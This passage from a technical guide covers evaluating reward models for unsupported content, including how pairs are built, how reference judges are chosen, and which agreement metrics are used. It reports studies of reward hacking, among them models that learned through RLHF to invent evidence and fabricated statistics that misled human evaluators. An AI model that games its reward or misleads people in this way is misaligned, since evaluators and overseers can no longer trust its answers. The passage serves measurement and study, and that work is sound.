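Training has pushed the trained model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so the reward model will usually favour its responses. Pooling the last three groups and comparing them with the first can hide the effect of this preference. As an extreme case, suppose a reward model picks the trained response 80% of the time, whatever it contains. Suppose also that when only one response has unsupported content, the judge picks the response without it 90% of the time, and that when neither has any, the judge picks the trained response 60% of the time.

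If the picks are otherwise unrelated, agreement is 56% when neither response has unsupported content, 26% when only the trained model's does, and 74% when only the base model's does. An equal mix of the two one-sided groups gives 50%, so Δ is 6 points. If the unsupported content is in the base model's response three times as often as in the trained model's, the mix gives 62% and Δ is −6 points. The reward model would then seem to do *better* when unsupported content is present, even though it ignores that content by construction. Reporting the two one-sided groups separately would show the problem.

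*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related comparison for models that answer questions about images. It takes the cases in which the reward scores the trained model's output higher than the supervised checkpoint's, and computes how often a stronger model classes the trained output as reward hacking. If that share exceeds the share among all outputs, the reward gains have fallen disproportionately on bad outputs. Yao and colleagues read this as evidence that training created new failures. However, their formula doesn't exclude cases where the checkpoint's output has the same failure, so some of the failures may be inherited. Sorting outputs into the four groups puts inherited failures under "both", separate from new ones.

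The groups can be small. If 30% of the trained model's responses and 40% of the base model's have unsupported content, and the two are independent, 1,000 prompts yield 420 pairs with none, 180 with it only in the trained response, 280 with it only in the base response and 120 with it in both. In practice, the two groups where only one response has it will probably be smaller, because a hard prompt tends to produce unsupported content from both models. The counts also depend on who marks the responses, so the same marker should apply the same threshold to both responses in a pair. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on customer-support agents, likewise compares checkpoints only under the same judge.

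Hard prompts cause another problem. They are more common in the groups with unsupported content, and a reward model may rank responses to them badly for unrelated reasons. Drawing several responses from each model helps. Four from each give 16 pairs per prompt, often spread over more than one group, so the tester can compare agreement between groups on the same prompts. (The 16 pairs share responses, so they carry less information than 16 separate ones.)

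Pairs that set an abstention against an answer stay outside these four groups.

### Panels, single models and edited answers

A tester who has no trained model yet, or who wants to compare many reward models, needs pairs from somewhere else.

One option is to draw each pair of responses from a panel of models. For the training and test data in *RAG-Reward*, Zhang and colleagues drew two models at random from a pool of 12 for each prompt. A panel supplies a wide range of quality and many different errors. But the two responses also differ in style and general ability, so a reward model can get many pairs right by recognising the response from the stronger model. Reward models also lean slightly towards the family of language models they were built from. Using 977 prompts with responses from eight models, Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a given family ranked its responses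 higher than other reward models did. This lean affects responses from a panel unequally, but it should affect both responses about equally when they come from trained and base models that share a lineage.

Drawing both responses from one model removes most of these differences. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and scored them all with VeriScore. They kept the pair with the largest gap in factual precision, provided that the gap was above 0.1 and the lengths were within 10% of each other. This produced 3,700 pairs from about 4,000 prompts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a similar method with eight responses. Both papers built pairs for DPO training, where a wide gap is useful. In a test, however, choosing the widest gap selects easy pairs. It also favors pairs that VeriScore has scored wrongly, since the most extreme of ten noisy scores is often extreme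 partly by chance.

A single model must also make enough errors to produce responses of varying quality. In a separate experiment, Malik and colleagues needed sets of 16 responses that varied in this way, but several current instruction-tuned models answered correctly too often, so they used a weaker model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. A tester studying a strong model can't switch to a weaker one without changing what is being tested, so harder prompts are the better solution.

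The last option is to take a good answer and put an error in it, for example by changing the Forth Bridge's opening year from 1890 to 1898. The tester then knows which version is wrong, and the two match in length, style and everything else. If the reward model prefers the edited version, it is probably failing to penalize the error. The weakness of this method is that models may make different kinds of errors from those a tester inserts.

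### Natural errors are harder than induced ones

Malik and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one accurate response out of four. For the inaccurate responses, they collected ordinary responses that happened to contain errors and responses from models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed.

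Malik and colleagues built three versions of the test, with rejected responses that had only natural errors, only induced errors, or a mixture. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models. They infer that reward models are good at detecting errors that a model was told to make. A test built from induced errors will therefore tend to overstate how well a reward model handles the errors it encounters in training. Natural errors alone gave too few items, so the published benchmark combines 213 items with natural errors and 269 with the easier induced ones.

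The paper reports the direction of the difference but gives no figures for its size, and label noise could explain part of it. An "inaccurate" label is probably right when a model was told to make an error, but less certain when it depends on GPT-4o's judgment that an ordinary response contains one. Each wrong label can count against a reward model that ranked the responses correctly. The second check by Claude reduces this problem but can't remove errors that both judges make. The experiment also didn't test errors edited into a finished answer, which may be easier or harder to spot depending on how well they fit the surrounding text.

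In the same experiment, Malik and colleagues compared items whose four responses all came from one model with items whose responses came from a mixed pool of models, and found no clear difference in difficulty. Reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. So for factual errors, mixing models seems to do less harm than inducing the errors.

### LegalRewardBench from start to finish

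LegalRewardBench is a test set of legal questions with supplied passages, and its construction shows how much each decision affects the final pairs. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*) built it from a panel of models and relied on natural errors.

The researchers started with 100 questions that experts had written about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each came with a reference answer and the passage that supports it, from a collection of 4,876 passages. For every question, they assembled six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the needed passage and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors and excluded every passage from the same numbered topic as the needed passage, so that a neighbouring section could not supply the answer. In each group of three, they chose the distractors for one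 set at random, for another by word overlap with the question (using a method called BM25), and for the third by similarity of meaning.

Four open-weight models, with 14 billion to 744 billion parameters, then answered each question from each set at temperature 0, giving 100 × 6 × 4 = 2,400 responses. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each response as an attempt, an abstention or unusable. It also labelled the attempts for faithfulness to the passages, and for correctness and completeness against the reference answer.

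An ordered rule turned these labels into preferences. If the needed passage was present, an attempt beat an abstention, and the more faithful of two attempts won. Correctness broke ties on faithfulness, and completeness broke any ties that remained. If the passage was absent, an abstention beat an attempt and nothing else counted. Each of the 600 combinations of question and passage set had four responses, which make six pairs, so there were 3,600 comparisons. Franzone and colleagues discarded the 2,380 that were ties under the rule, leaving 1,220 pairs.

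| What decided the pair | Pairs | Mean tokens, preferred | Mean tokens, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt over abstention, passage present | 610 | 94 | 11 |
| Abstention over attempt, passage absent | 347 | 12 | 104 |
| Faithfulness | 169 | 77 (last three rows together) | 78 (last three rows together) |
| Correctness | 56 | | |
| Completeness | 38 | | |

In 78% of the pairs, one response is an abstention and the other is an answer. Only 14% compare two answers on faithfulness. The test split of 156 pairs has just 12 of these, so each one shifts the measured agreement on faithfulness by 8 percentage points. A reward model that always prefers an answer to an abstention, and guesses on everything else, gets 61% of the 1,220 pairs right without using the passages.

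When the needed passage was missing, the models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time with random distractors, but only 74% of the time with distractors that resembled the question. Using plausible but insufficient passages is therefore a simple way to get natural errors without telling a model to make any.

The rule also puts attempting an answer ahead of faithfulness, so an answer that contradicts the passages still beats an abstention whenever the needed passage is present. That is defensible if the main concern is needless refusal, but a preferred response can then contain unsupported content. When the needed passage is absent, the rule has the opposite problem and ranks some answers below an abstention even though they are labeled as fully supported by the supplied passages. The models attempted about 230 answers in these cases, but only about 160 attempts in the whole collection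 were labeled below "fully supported", so at least 70 or so of the 230 were labeled fully supported. Another passage may have answered the question, or the answer may have claimed very little. Anyone using the set to study unsupported content should re-sort the pairs by faithfulness label instead of relying on the rule's categories.

### What discarded ties and length differences do

In an ordinary comparison, ties are mostly close calls, so discarding them makes the test easier. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* treats a pair as an abstention when the judge picks the same position in both orders, which one judge did on 23.8% of pairs. That judge agreed with the paper's reference reward on 87.0% of the remaining pairs. Counting each abstention as half an agreement lowers the rate to about 79%.

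Human judges may tie more often than models do. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blinded comparison between an RL-trained model and its base model. By majority verdict of four language models, the trained model won 63.3% of pairs, lost 13.3% and tied 23.3%. By human majority, it won 50.7% and lost 8.7%, which leaves about 41% of pairs without a winner. Excluding the pairs without a winner hides this difference, because the trained model's win rate is then 83% with the model judges and 85% with the human judges.

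Discarding ties can inflate Δ, because two sound responses probably tie more often than a sound one and a faulty one. Discarding ties would then remove more closely matched pairs from the group without unsupported content, which raises agreement there. The problem is worse in LegalRewardBench, where two faithful, correct and complete answers always tie. Only the 94 pairs decided by correctness or completeness compare two attempts with the same faithfulness label, a small baseline for the other 169. Keeping the ties and reporting their share in each group avoids the problem.

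Since the strict rule fails long responses more often, a reward model's preference about length can be mistaken for sensitivity to unsupported content. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, and the trained model's response makes 25 claims while the base model's makes 5. Only the trained response has unsupported content in 56% of pairs, and only the base response does in 6%. When only one response has unsupported content, it is therefore the longer one about nine times out of ten. A reward model that simply prefers short responses would appear to detect unsupported content very well, while one that prefers long responses would appear unable to detect it.

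Chen and colleagues' limit of 10% on the length difference removes most of this effect, but at a price. If training taught the model to pad its answers with invented detail, the limit throws out exactly the pairs that would show it. Rewriting responses to equal length has its own cost. Franzone and colleagues made a second version of LegalRewardBench for which a model expanded the short refusals. Where the rejected response was a needless refusal, they had the model replace it with a confident answer from general knowledge that ignored the passages. The lengths became more similar, but a pair that had tested needless refusal now tested an induced error. (They also trained on such pairs, with large gains.)

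It is better to keep every pair as the models wrote it, record both lengths, and report agreement separately for pairs where the response with unsupported content is longer and pairs where it is shorter. If agreement is high in the first group and low in the second, the reward model is probably responding to length.

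## Choosing the reference judge

The reference judge decides which response in each pair is better, so its mistakes distort the reward model's result. These mistakes can also make the reward model look better than it is. For example, if the judge and the reward model both prefer a response because of the same invented detail, the pair counts as an agreement.

### Better overall or better supported

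The question matters as much as who answers it. Suppose a user supplies this short passage and asks when and how workers built the bridge:

> The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge in Scotland. Construction began in 1882, and the bridge opened in 1890.

| Response | Better overall? | Better supported? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: "Construction began in 1882, and the bridge opened in 1890. The passage doesn't describe the building work." | no | yes |
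| B: "Construction ran from 1882 to 1890. Workers sank iron caissons for the foundations, then built steel cantilevers outwards from three towers." | yes | no |

Everything in B is true, and most people curious about the bridge would prefer it. But the passage supports only the dates in B, so a judge who goes by the passage should pick A. If the test measures faithfulness to the passage but the judge goes by truth and readers' preferences, the test will wrongly score a reward model as correct for preferring B.

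Judge prompts often ask only about overall quality. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), for example, used a prompt that asks GPT-4 which assistant follows instructions better and is more helpful and harmless. The prompt warns against off-topic detail and favouring a response for its length or position, but it doesn't mention evidence.

The wording of the prompt can change a judge's accuracy even when one response is definitely right. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two widely used judge prompts, having it choose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same problem. It picked the correct one 68% of the time with one prompt and 59% with the other, where guessing would give 50%. On competition mathematics, the figures were 86% and 63%. A description of a reference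 judge therefore needs to include the prompt as well as the model.

### Support first, then completeness

A judge who considers only support will reward responses with almost no content. The usual remedy is an ordered rule like the one in LegalRewardBench, which ranks the better-supported response higher and uses completeness only to break ties.

Ranking by the ordered rule, which compares support first, can give a different result from averaging the support and completeness scores. Suppose a judge gives response A 1 for support and 0.4 for completeness, and gives response B 0.6 and 1. The average puts B ahead, 0.8 to 0.7, because its extra detail outweighs the missing support. Under the ordered rule, A wins because its support score is higher, regardless of how much detail B adds.

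The number of support levels also matters. If the judge uses the exact share of supported claims, ties are rare, so completeness rarely decides. A response with 18 of 20 claims supported (90%) would lose to one with 10 of 11 (91%), however much the second left out. Franzone and colleagues use four levels in LegalRewardBench: fully supported, partially supported, unsupported and contradicted. An answer is "unsupported" if its main conclusion lacks support and "partially supported" if only a secondary claim does. Both responses in the example would probably be "partially supported", so completeness would decide between them.

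The labels are adapted from ContextualJudgeBench, an earlier benchmark for judging answers against supplied text. Correctness was added, and conciseness was dropped because it was considered too subjective for legal questions. Storing each label as well as the final verdict lets a tester reorder the criteria later without judging the answers again.

### Six kinds of judge

| Judge | Evidence it has | Cost | Typical failure on unsupported content |
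| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary human raters | the responses, and the source if they have time to read it | a few dollars a verdict | accepting specific, fluent claims without checking |
| Experts with the source | the source and their own knowledge | highest | crediting true statements that the source lacks |
| A stronger language model | whatever is in its prompt, plus what it learned in training | low | relying on what it learned in training; sharing errors with the reward model |
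| Several models voting | the same | low, times the number of models | outvoting the one judge that noticed |
| A "gold" reward model | usually only the prompt and the response | very low | repeating the preferences of the raters behind its training data |
| A known reference answer | the correct final answer | almost nothing once the answer exists | passing invented reasoning that ends in the right answer |

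**Human raters.** Frick and colleagues took 16,038 votes by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous responses to their own prompts. They avoided model judges and experts because they thought these would introduce bias. The votes cover a wide variety of real requests, but voters often don't know the answers to their own questions and don't have to look them up. The best model judge in the study, which combined several models, matched the votes only 68.6% of the time.

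These votes do predict popularity. Frick and colleagues trained the same language model separately against each of nine reward models and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena. Of the measures they tried, a reward model's accuracy on the original votes best predicted how users rated the model trained with it. Its correctness on problems with known answers was a weaker predictor. Since both the predictor and the outcome were based on votes from the same site, this is not evidence that voters notice unsupported content.

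An expert who has the source and enough time comes closest to what a faithfulness test needs, but experts are too expensive to judge every pair. They may also overlook unsupported claims that they know to be true. For example, an engineer who knows how the Forth Bridge was built may read B and not notice that the passage never mentions caissons. The instructions should therefore require experts to identify the sentence in the source that supports each claim.

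**Reference answers.** Frick and colleagues based their second set of labels on 2,555 prompts from benchmarks with automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, with 32 responses to each prompt. Style doesn't affect these checks, and they take very few resources to run. But they don't assess how a response reached its answer. On a multiple-choice question, a model can guess the right letter and invent the justification. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct, partly to avoid such guesses. This reduces the problem, but checking against a reference answer still gives two correct responses the same label, even when only one has sound evidence behind it.

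In a controlled experiment, researchers can use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller reward model learns from those labels. The researchers then train a language model against the smaller reward model and score its responses with both reward models. If the smaller model's scores keep rising while the gold scores fall, the language model is exploiting the smaller model's errors. The method is attractive because researchers can get gold scores for any number of responses and measure exactly how far the smaller model's scores depart from them.

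A gold reward model is better suited to studying reward hacking in general than to studying unsupported content. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards: what developers want, such as correctness; what people approve when they have limited time; and what the reward model scores. A gold reward model trained on ordinary human preferences imitates the second. If raters don't penalize unsupported content, the gold model won't either, and a smaller model can then match it perfectly and be just as wrong. Using a larger model is not enough to fix this, since most existing reward models do little better than chance on ContextualJudgeBench.

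Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same human preferences, varying only the order of the training data, and averaged their scores. The average contradicted the human label for about a quarter of the training pairs. They then had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the average score most strongly favored that label, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where the score most strongly contradicted it. The average score was evidently good at identifying doubtful labels. But all ten models learned from the same raters, so averaging their scores can reveal a rater's occasional mistake but not a mistake that most raters make.

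### When judges agree and are still wrong

The best-known evidence for model judges is their agreement with people. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported 91% agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators, compared with 93% among the annotators. The annotators did not know which model had written which response, and GPT-4 received the responses in random order. The 2024 figure for GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest, but papers still make this kind of comparison.

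Both numbers are far above the 63% agreement that the same paper quotes between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers, or the 72.6% among InstructGPT's raters. One reason may be that many of the comparisons were lopsided. On harmlessness prompts in the third round of training, GPT-4 gave the trained model 69% wins, 28% ties and 3% losses against its base model, and humans gave it 72%, 22% and 6%. Two judges choosing verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 56% of the time. The judges were also answering a question about helpfulness and harm, so a judge could agree with people on 91% of such pairs and be poor at spotting unsupported content, particularly if the people missed it too.

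*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares model judges with the normal range of agreement between humans and classes models that exceed it by more than one standard deviation as "super-consistent". A judge can be more consistent than people without being more accurate.

For LegalRewardBench, Franzone and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, against three other language models (Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 120B). These models relabelled all the responses that GPT-OSS-120B had labelled, and the researchers rebuilt the preferences from the new labels. Of the 1,220 pairs, 1,119 (91.7%) kept their direction and only 15 (1.2%) reversed.

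That sounds robust, but most pairs in the set compare an answer with an abstention, which is easy to label.

| Label | Average agreement between two judges | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered or abstained | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the kappa scale to more than two judges. For faithfulness, the judges beat chance by 9.6 points out of a possible 25.3, which gives a kappa of 0.38. Franzone and colleagues point out that 86% of the answers were labeled "fully supported", which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa. That is true, but a test of unsupported content depends on the other 14%.

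Although 91.7% of all pairs kept their direction, only about 62% of those decided by faithfulness, correctness or completeness did. Pairs decided by answering or abstaining kept their direction 99.8% of the time, which accounts for about 955 of the 1,119 pairs that kept it. That leaves about 164 of the other 263. Only 15 pairs reversed in all, so most of the rest must have become ties. The choice of judge therefore matters most for the pairs in LegalRewardBench that a tester would use to study unsupported content.

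Even unanimous judges can be wrong, because their errors overlap. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The overlap was stronger among accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. For the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. (Some of the 51 may be mistakes in the answer key.)

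A different type of judge does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automatic grader, and found that the two agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model made confidently, even when they were explicitly told not to read too literally, a problem that the decision model's maker warns about.

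When testing a reward model, the main concern is that it may make the same errors as the judge. Suppose each picks the wrong response on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). If they make the same errors, they agree on 100%, even though the reward model is equally accurate in both cases. Shared errors can easily arise when one language model labels the reward model's training data and then serves as the reference judge.

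### Judges that favour their own outputs

Counting how often a model votes for itself doesn't measure bias, because its responses may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to separate the two. Nine language models each answered 596 prompts, and then scored all 5,364 responses on six qualities, including faithfulness. Three trained people scored every response as well. The researchers fitted, in slightly simplified form,

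$$s = \delta + \beta h + \gamma\,[\text{own response}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}] + \text{error}$$

where s is the judge's score and h the average human score. Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The term δ captures how lenient the judge is with everyone, and β how closely it follows the human scores. What remains is favouritism: γ towards its own responses and λ towards other models from the same developer. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so for two responses that people score at 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

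Real biases were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses and those of their families by roughly 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.9 and 1. That was still about as large as the gap between the two models, so it could decide which ranked first. Both were more biased on "logical correctness", which includes factual accuracy, than on other qualities. Mistral Large favoured itself more on faithfulness than on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B underrated the faithfulness of its own responses.

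The faithfulness results deserve some caution. Human raters saw hardly any difference in faithfulness between the models, which leaves little to measure the judges against. The raters' agreement across all six qualities was also modest once corrected for chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect), though all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. The overall pattern still held when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from an outside model family.

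A judge's self-bias, like reward models' preference for their own family, should do the most harm in pairs from a mixed panel. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend using judges from several families when no human scores are available. This should reduce favouritism, but it can't remove the errors that the families share.

### Do people become worse judges of RLHF outputs?

Human verdicts are not a safe fallback, because Wen and colleagues found that people judged a model's responses less accurately after RLHF than before it. In the main task, a language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and did not know whether the response came from before or after RLHF. The answer key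 came from groups of three to five readers who had no time limit. In a second task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong responses accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
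| Programming, two simple unit tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators were right less than half the time. The language models had hardly become more accurate, but people approved of their responses 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The last column compares only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the increase. Evaluators used the full three minutes both times, so less effort doesn't explain it either.

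Unsupported content was part of the reason. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but before RLHF the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, one response about open-access publishing used made-up statistics to support the wrong option, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the training code cut each story to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples then lacked the text needed to find the answer. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument. The language model mostly couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check answers against the story, so training could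 reward little besides persuasive argument.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original training. When they truncated the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward went up. Access to the full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the reasoning step must also have helped eliminate reward hacking.

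*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version, includes the original authors' reply. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long texts. The second point reasonably describes much human feedback. But their paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning either limitation, and a model that can't read the story can gain little reward by being honest.

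The re-analysis greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people, but it covers only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. It does not challenge the finding that matters for choosing a judge, which is that these evaluators accepted more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained than before. Three minutes is far too little to read 5,000 tokens, so they were judging largely by how the argument sounded. Human verdicts collected that way can be biased towards the trained model on the pairs where its unsupported content is convincing.

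### A procedure for collecting verdicts

1. **Show the evidence.** The judge gets the whole source text, or the search results if the test is about factuality. The tester checks that no length limit has cut anything off. Human judges get enough time to read it.
2. **Hide the authors.** Model names and other identifying marks come out of the responses. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, no human judge sees the same question twice, since the second response would benefit from what the judge learned from the first.
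3. **Ask about support separately.** The judge labels each response for support and then for completeness, citing the passage behind each support label. The ordered rule turns the labels into a verdict.
4. **Swap the order.** A judge that reads both responses together does so twice, once in each order. If the verdict changes, the pair is a tie.
5. **Avoid relatives.** The judge should come from a different family than the model that labelled the reward model's training data, and from a different family than the models that wrote the responses.
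6. **Audit every group by hand.** Two people with the source and no short deadline recheck a random sample from each of the four groups of pairs, without seeing the earlier verdicts. The sample has to include pairs on which the judge and the reward model agree, because their shared errors are all there.

With 100 audited pairs in a group, an observed judge error rate of 10% has a margin of about 6 points either way. That is precise enough to show whether a judge is reliable on pairs without unsupported content but poor on the rest. If so, human verdicts should replace the judge's in the groups where it fails.

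## Computing agreement and reading a difference

Suppose agreement is 74% on pairs without unsupported content and 65% on pairs with it. The gap may mean that unsupported content makes the reward model rank responses less accurately. It may also come from the reward model's fixed preference for one of the two language models, from a judge that makes more mistakes on one group of pairs, or from chance.

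### Which question each measure answers

Franzone and colleagues write agreement, or pairwise accuracy, as

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i, r_i^{+}) > s(x_i, r_i^{-})\big]$$

where s is the reward model's score, r⁺ is the response that the judge prefers and r⁻ is the other one. The bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Several other measures are in common use.

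| Measure | Question | Result of guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise accuracy | How often does the reward model pick the judge's winner? | 50% |
| Best-of-four accuracy | How often does the one good response in four get the top score? | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | What is the average of its accuracy on the trained model's wins and on the base model's wins? | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed what the two sets of picks would give by chance? | 0 |
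| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | How often does a random good case score above a random bad one? | 50% |
| Rank correlation | How closely does a whole ranking match the judge's ranking? | 0 |

Malik and colleagues chose best-of-four accuracy as the main measure in RewardBench 2, partly because its lower chance level leaves more room between guessing and a good score. The same reward model scores lower on this measure than on pairwise accuracy. If the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, a reward model that orders 80% of pairs correctly finds the good response among four only about 61% of the time.

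AUC pools cases from many prompts, but raw reward scores aren't comparable across prompts. Frick and colleagues therefore rescale the scores of the 32 responses to each prompt to run from 0 to 1. With comparison pairs, a tester can instead score each pair by subtracting the base response's reward from the trained response's reward, and label it with the judge's pick. AUC is then the chance that this difference is larger on a pair the trained model won than on one it lost.

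The two common rank correlations are Kendall's tau, which counts correctly ordered pairs, and Spearman's rho, which correlates the ranks. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 80% gives a tau of 0.6. Both can be high when a tester ranks whole language models, even if the reward model often misjudges single responses. In the data from Frick and colleagues, the reward model Athene-RM-70B matched only 66.6% of individual human votes, yet its ranking of 20 language models had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Averaging over many votes removes most of the individual errors, but RLHF doesn't benefit from this because it scores responses one at a time.

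### Counting ties

The formula for pairwise accuracy has no place for a tie. Machine translation researchers ran into this problem earlier, because better systems produce more translations with no errors at all. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that expert scores tied on 42% to 53% of pairs. They propose counting a correctly predicted tie as a success:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{eq}} = \frac{\text{pairs ordered correctly} + \text{pairs tied in both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

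In one example, human raters give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which ranks six pairs that the raters tied. Three older versions of Kendall's tau give the second metric a perfect 1.0 because they leave out pairs that the raters tied. A newer measure that also counts ties gives the first metric 93% and the second 60%.

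A scalar reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, so it would fail on nearly every tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat score gaps below a threshold as ties, and choose the threshold that gives the best result. For a test of unsupported content, the threshold should be chosen using separate pairs and be the same for every group, because tuning it for each group could create or hide a difference between groups.

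Discarding hard cases can also inflate a metric's measured agreement with human scores. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few buckets, its average correlation with human scores rose a lot. In some sets, every translation now had the same score, so the correlation was undefined and the set dropped out of the average. These sets tended to be the hard ones.

### Why summed log-probabilities favour short answers

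Testers sometimes use an ordinary language model as the scorer by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the tokens of a response. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

In LegalRewardBench, where the needed passage is missing, the average abstention has about 12 tokens and the average answer about 104. If the scorer gives each token of the abstention a log-probability of −0.5 (a probability of 61%), the total is −6. To beat that, the answer needs an average log-probability above −0.058 per token (a probability of about 94%). The abstention therefore scores higher almost regardless of what the passages contain, because it is so much shorter. That ranking is correct here, but a needless refusal would score higher for the same reason.

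Length normalisation divides the total by the number of tokens, T:

$$\ell(x, r) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

The sum of a response's token log-probabilities measures how probable the whole response is, while the average measures how predictable its typical token is. The two can rank the same pair differently. Suppose an answer's log-probabilities sum to −31 and average −0.3, while an abstention's sum to −6 and average −0.5. The abstention has the higher sum, but the answer has the higher average. Agreement figures from the two scoring rules are therefore not comparable.

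Franzone and colleagues used the sum on ContextualJudgeBench, to match earlier work, and the average on LegalRewardBench. With the sum, the untuned open-weight models were right on 79% to 92% of the question-answering pairs that test conciseness, but on only 24% to 40% of those that test completeness. A rule of always picking the shorter response would produce much the same pattern. Skywork-Reward-8B, which outputs a score directly, got 37% and 50%. (Two other specialist models did lean towards concise responses, so a model built for judging isn't necessarily free of the problem.)

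Averaging removes the automatic penalty for length, but the score still doesn't measure support, because a stock refusal and a plausible invented date are both highly predictable. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model also has no automatic penalty for length, since an extra token can raise or lower it.

### A reward model that always picks the trained model

Suppose a reward model always scores the trained model's response higher, regardless of what either response contains. The test has 200 pairs with no unsupported content and 100 pairs in which only the trained model's response contains unsupported content.

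| | No unsupported content | Only in the trained response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge prefers the trained response | 150 | 40 |
| Judge prefers the base response | 50 | 60 |
| Reward model picks the trained response | 200 | 100 |
| Agreement | 75% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |

Agreement falls by 35 points from the first group to the second because the judge prefers the trained model's responses less often. The reward model prefers the trained model's response in every pair, so it is right on every pair that the trained model won and wrong on every pair that the base model won. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (100% + 0%)/2 = 50% in both groups, which means it can't tell better responses from worse ones in either group.

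The misranked pairs are still a problem for training. The reward model scores the worse response higher on 60% of the pairs with unsupported content and on 25% of the others. The fall in agreement correctly measures this increase in misranking, but it isn't evidence that unsupported content interferes with the ranking.

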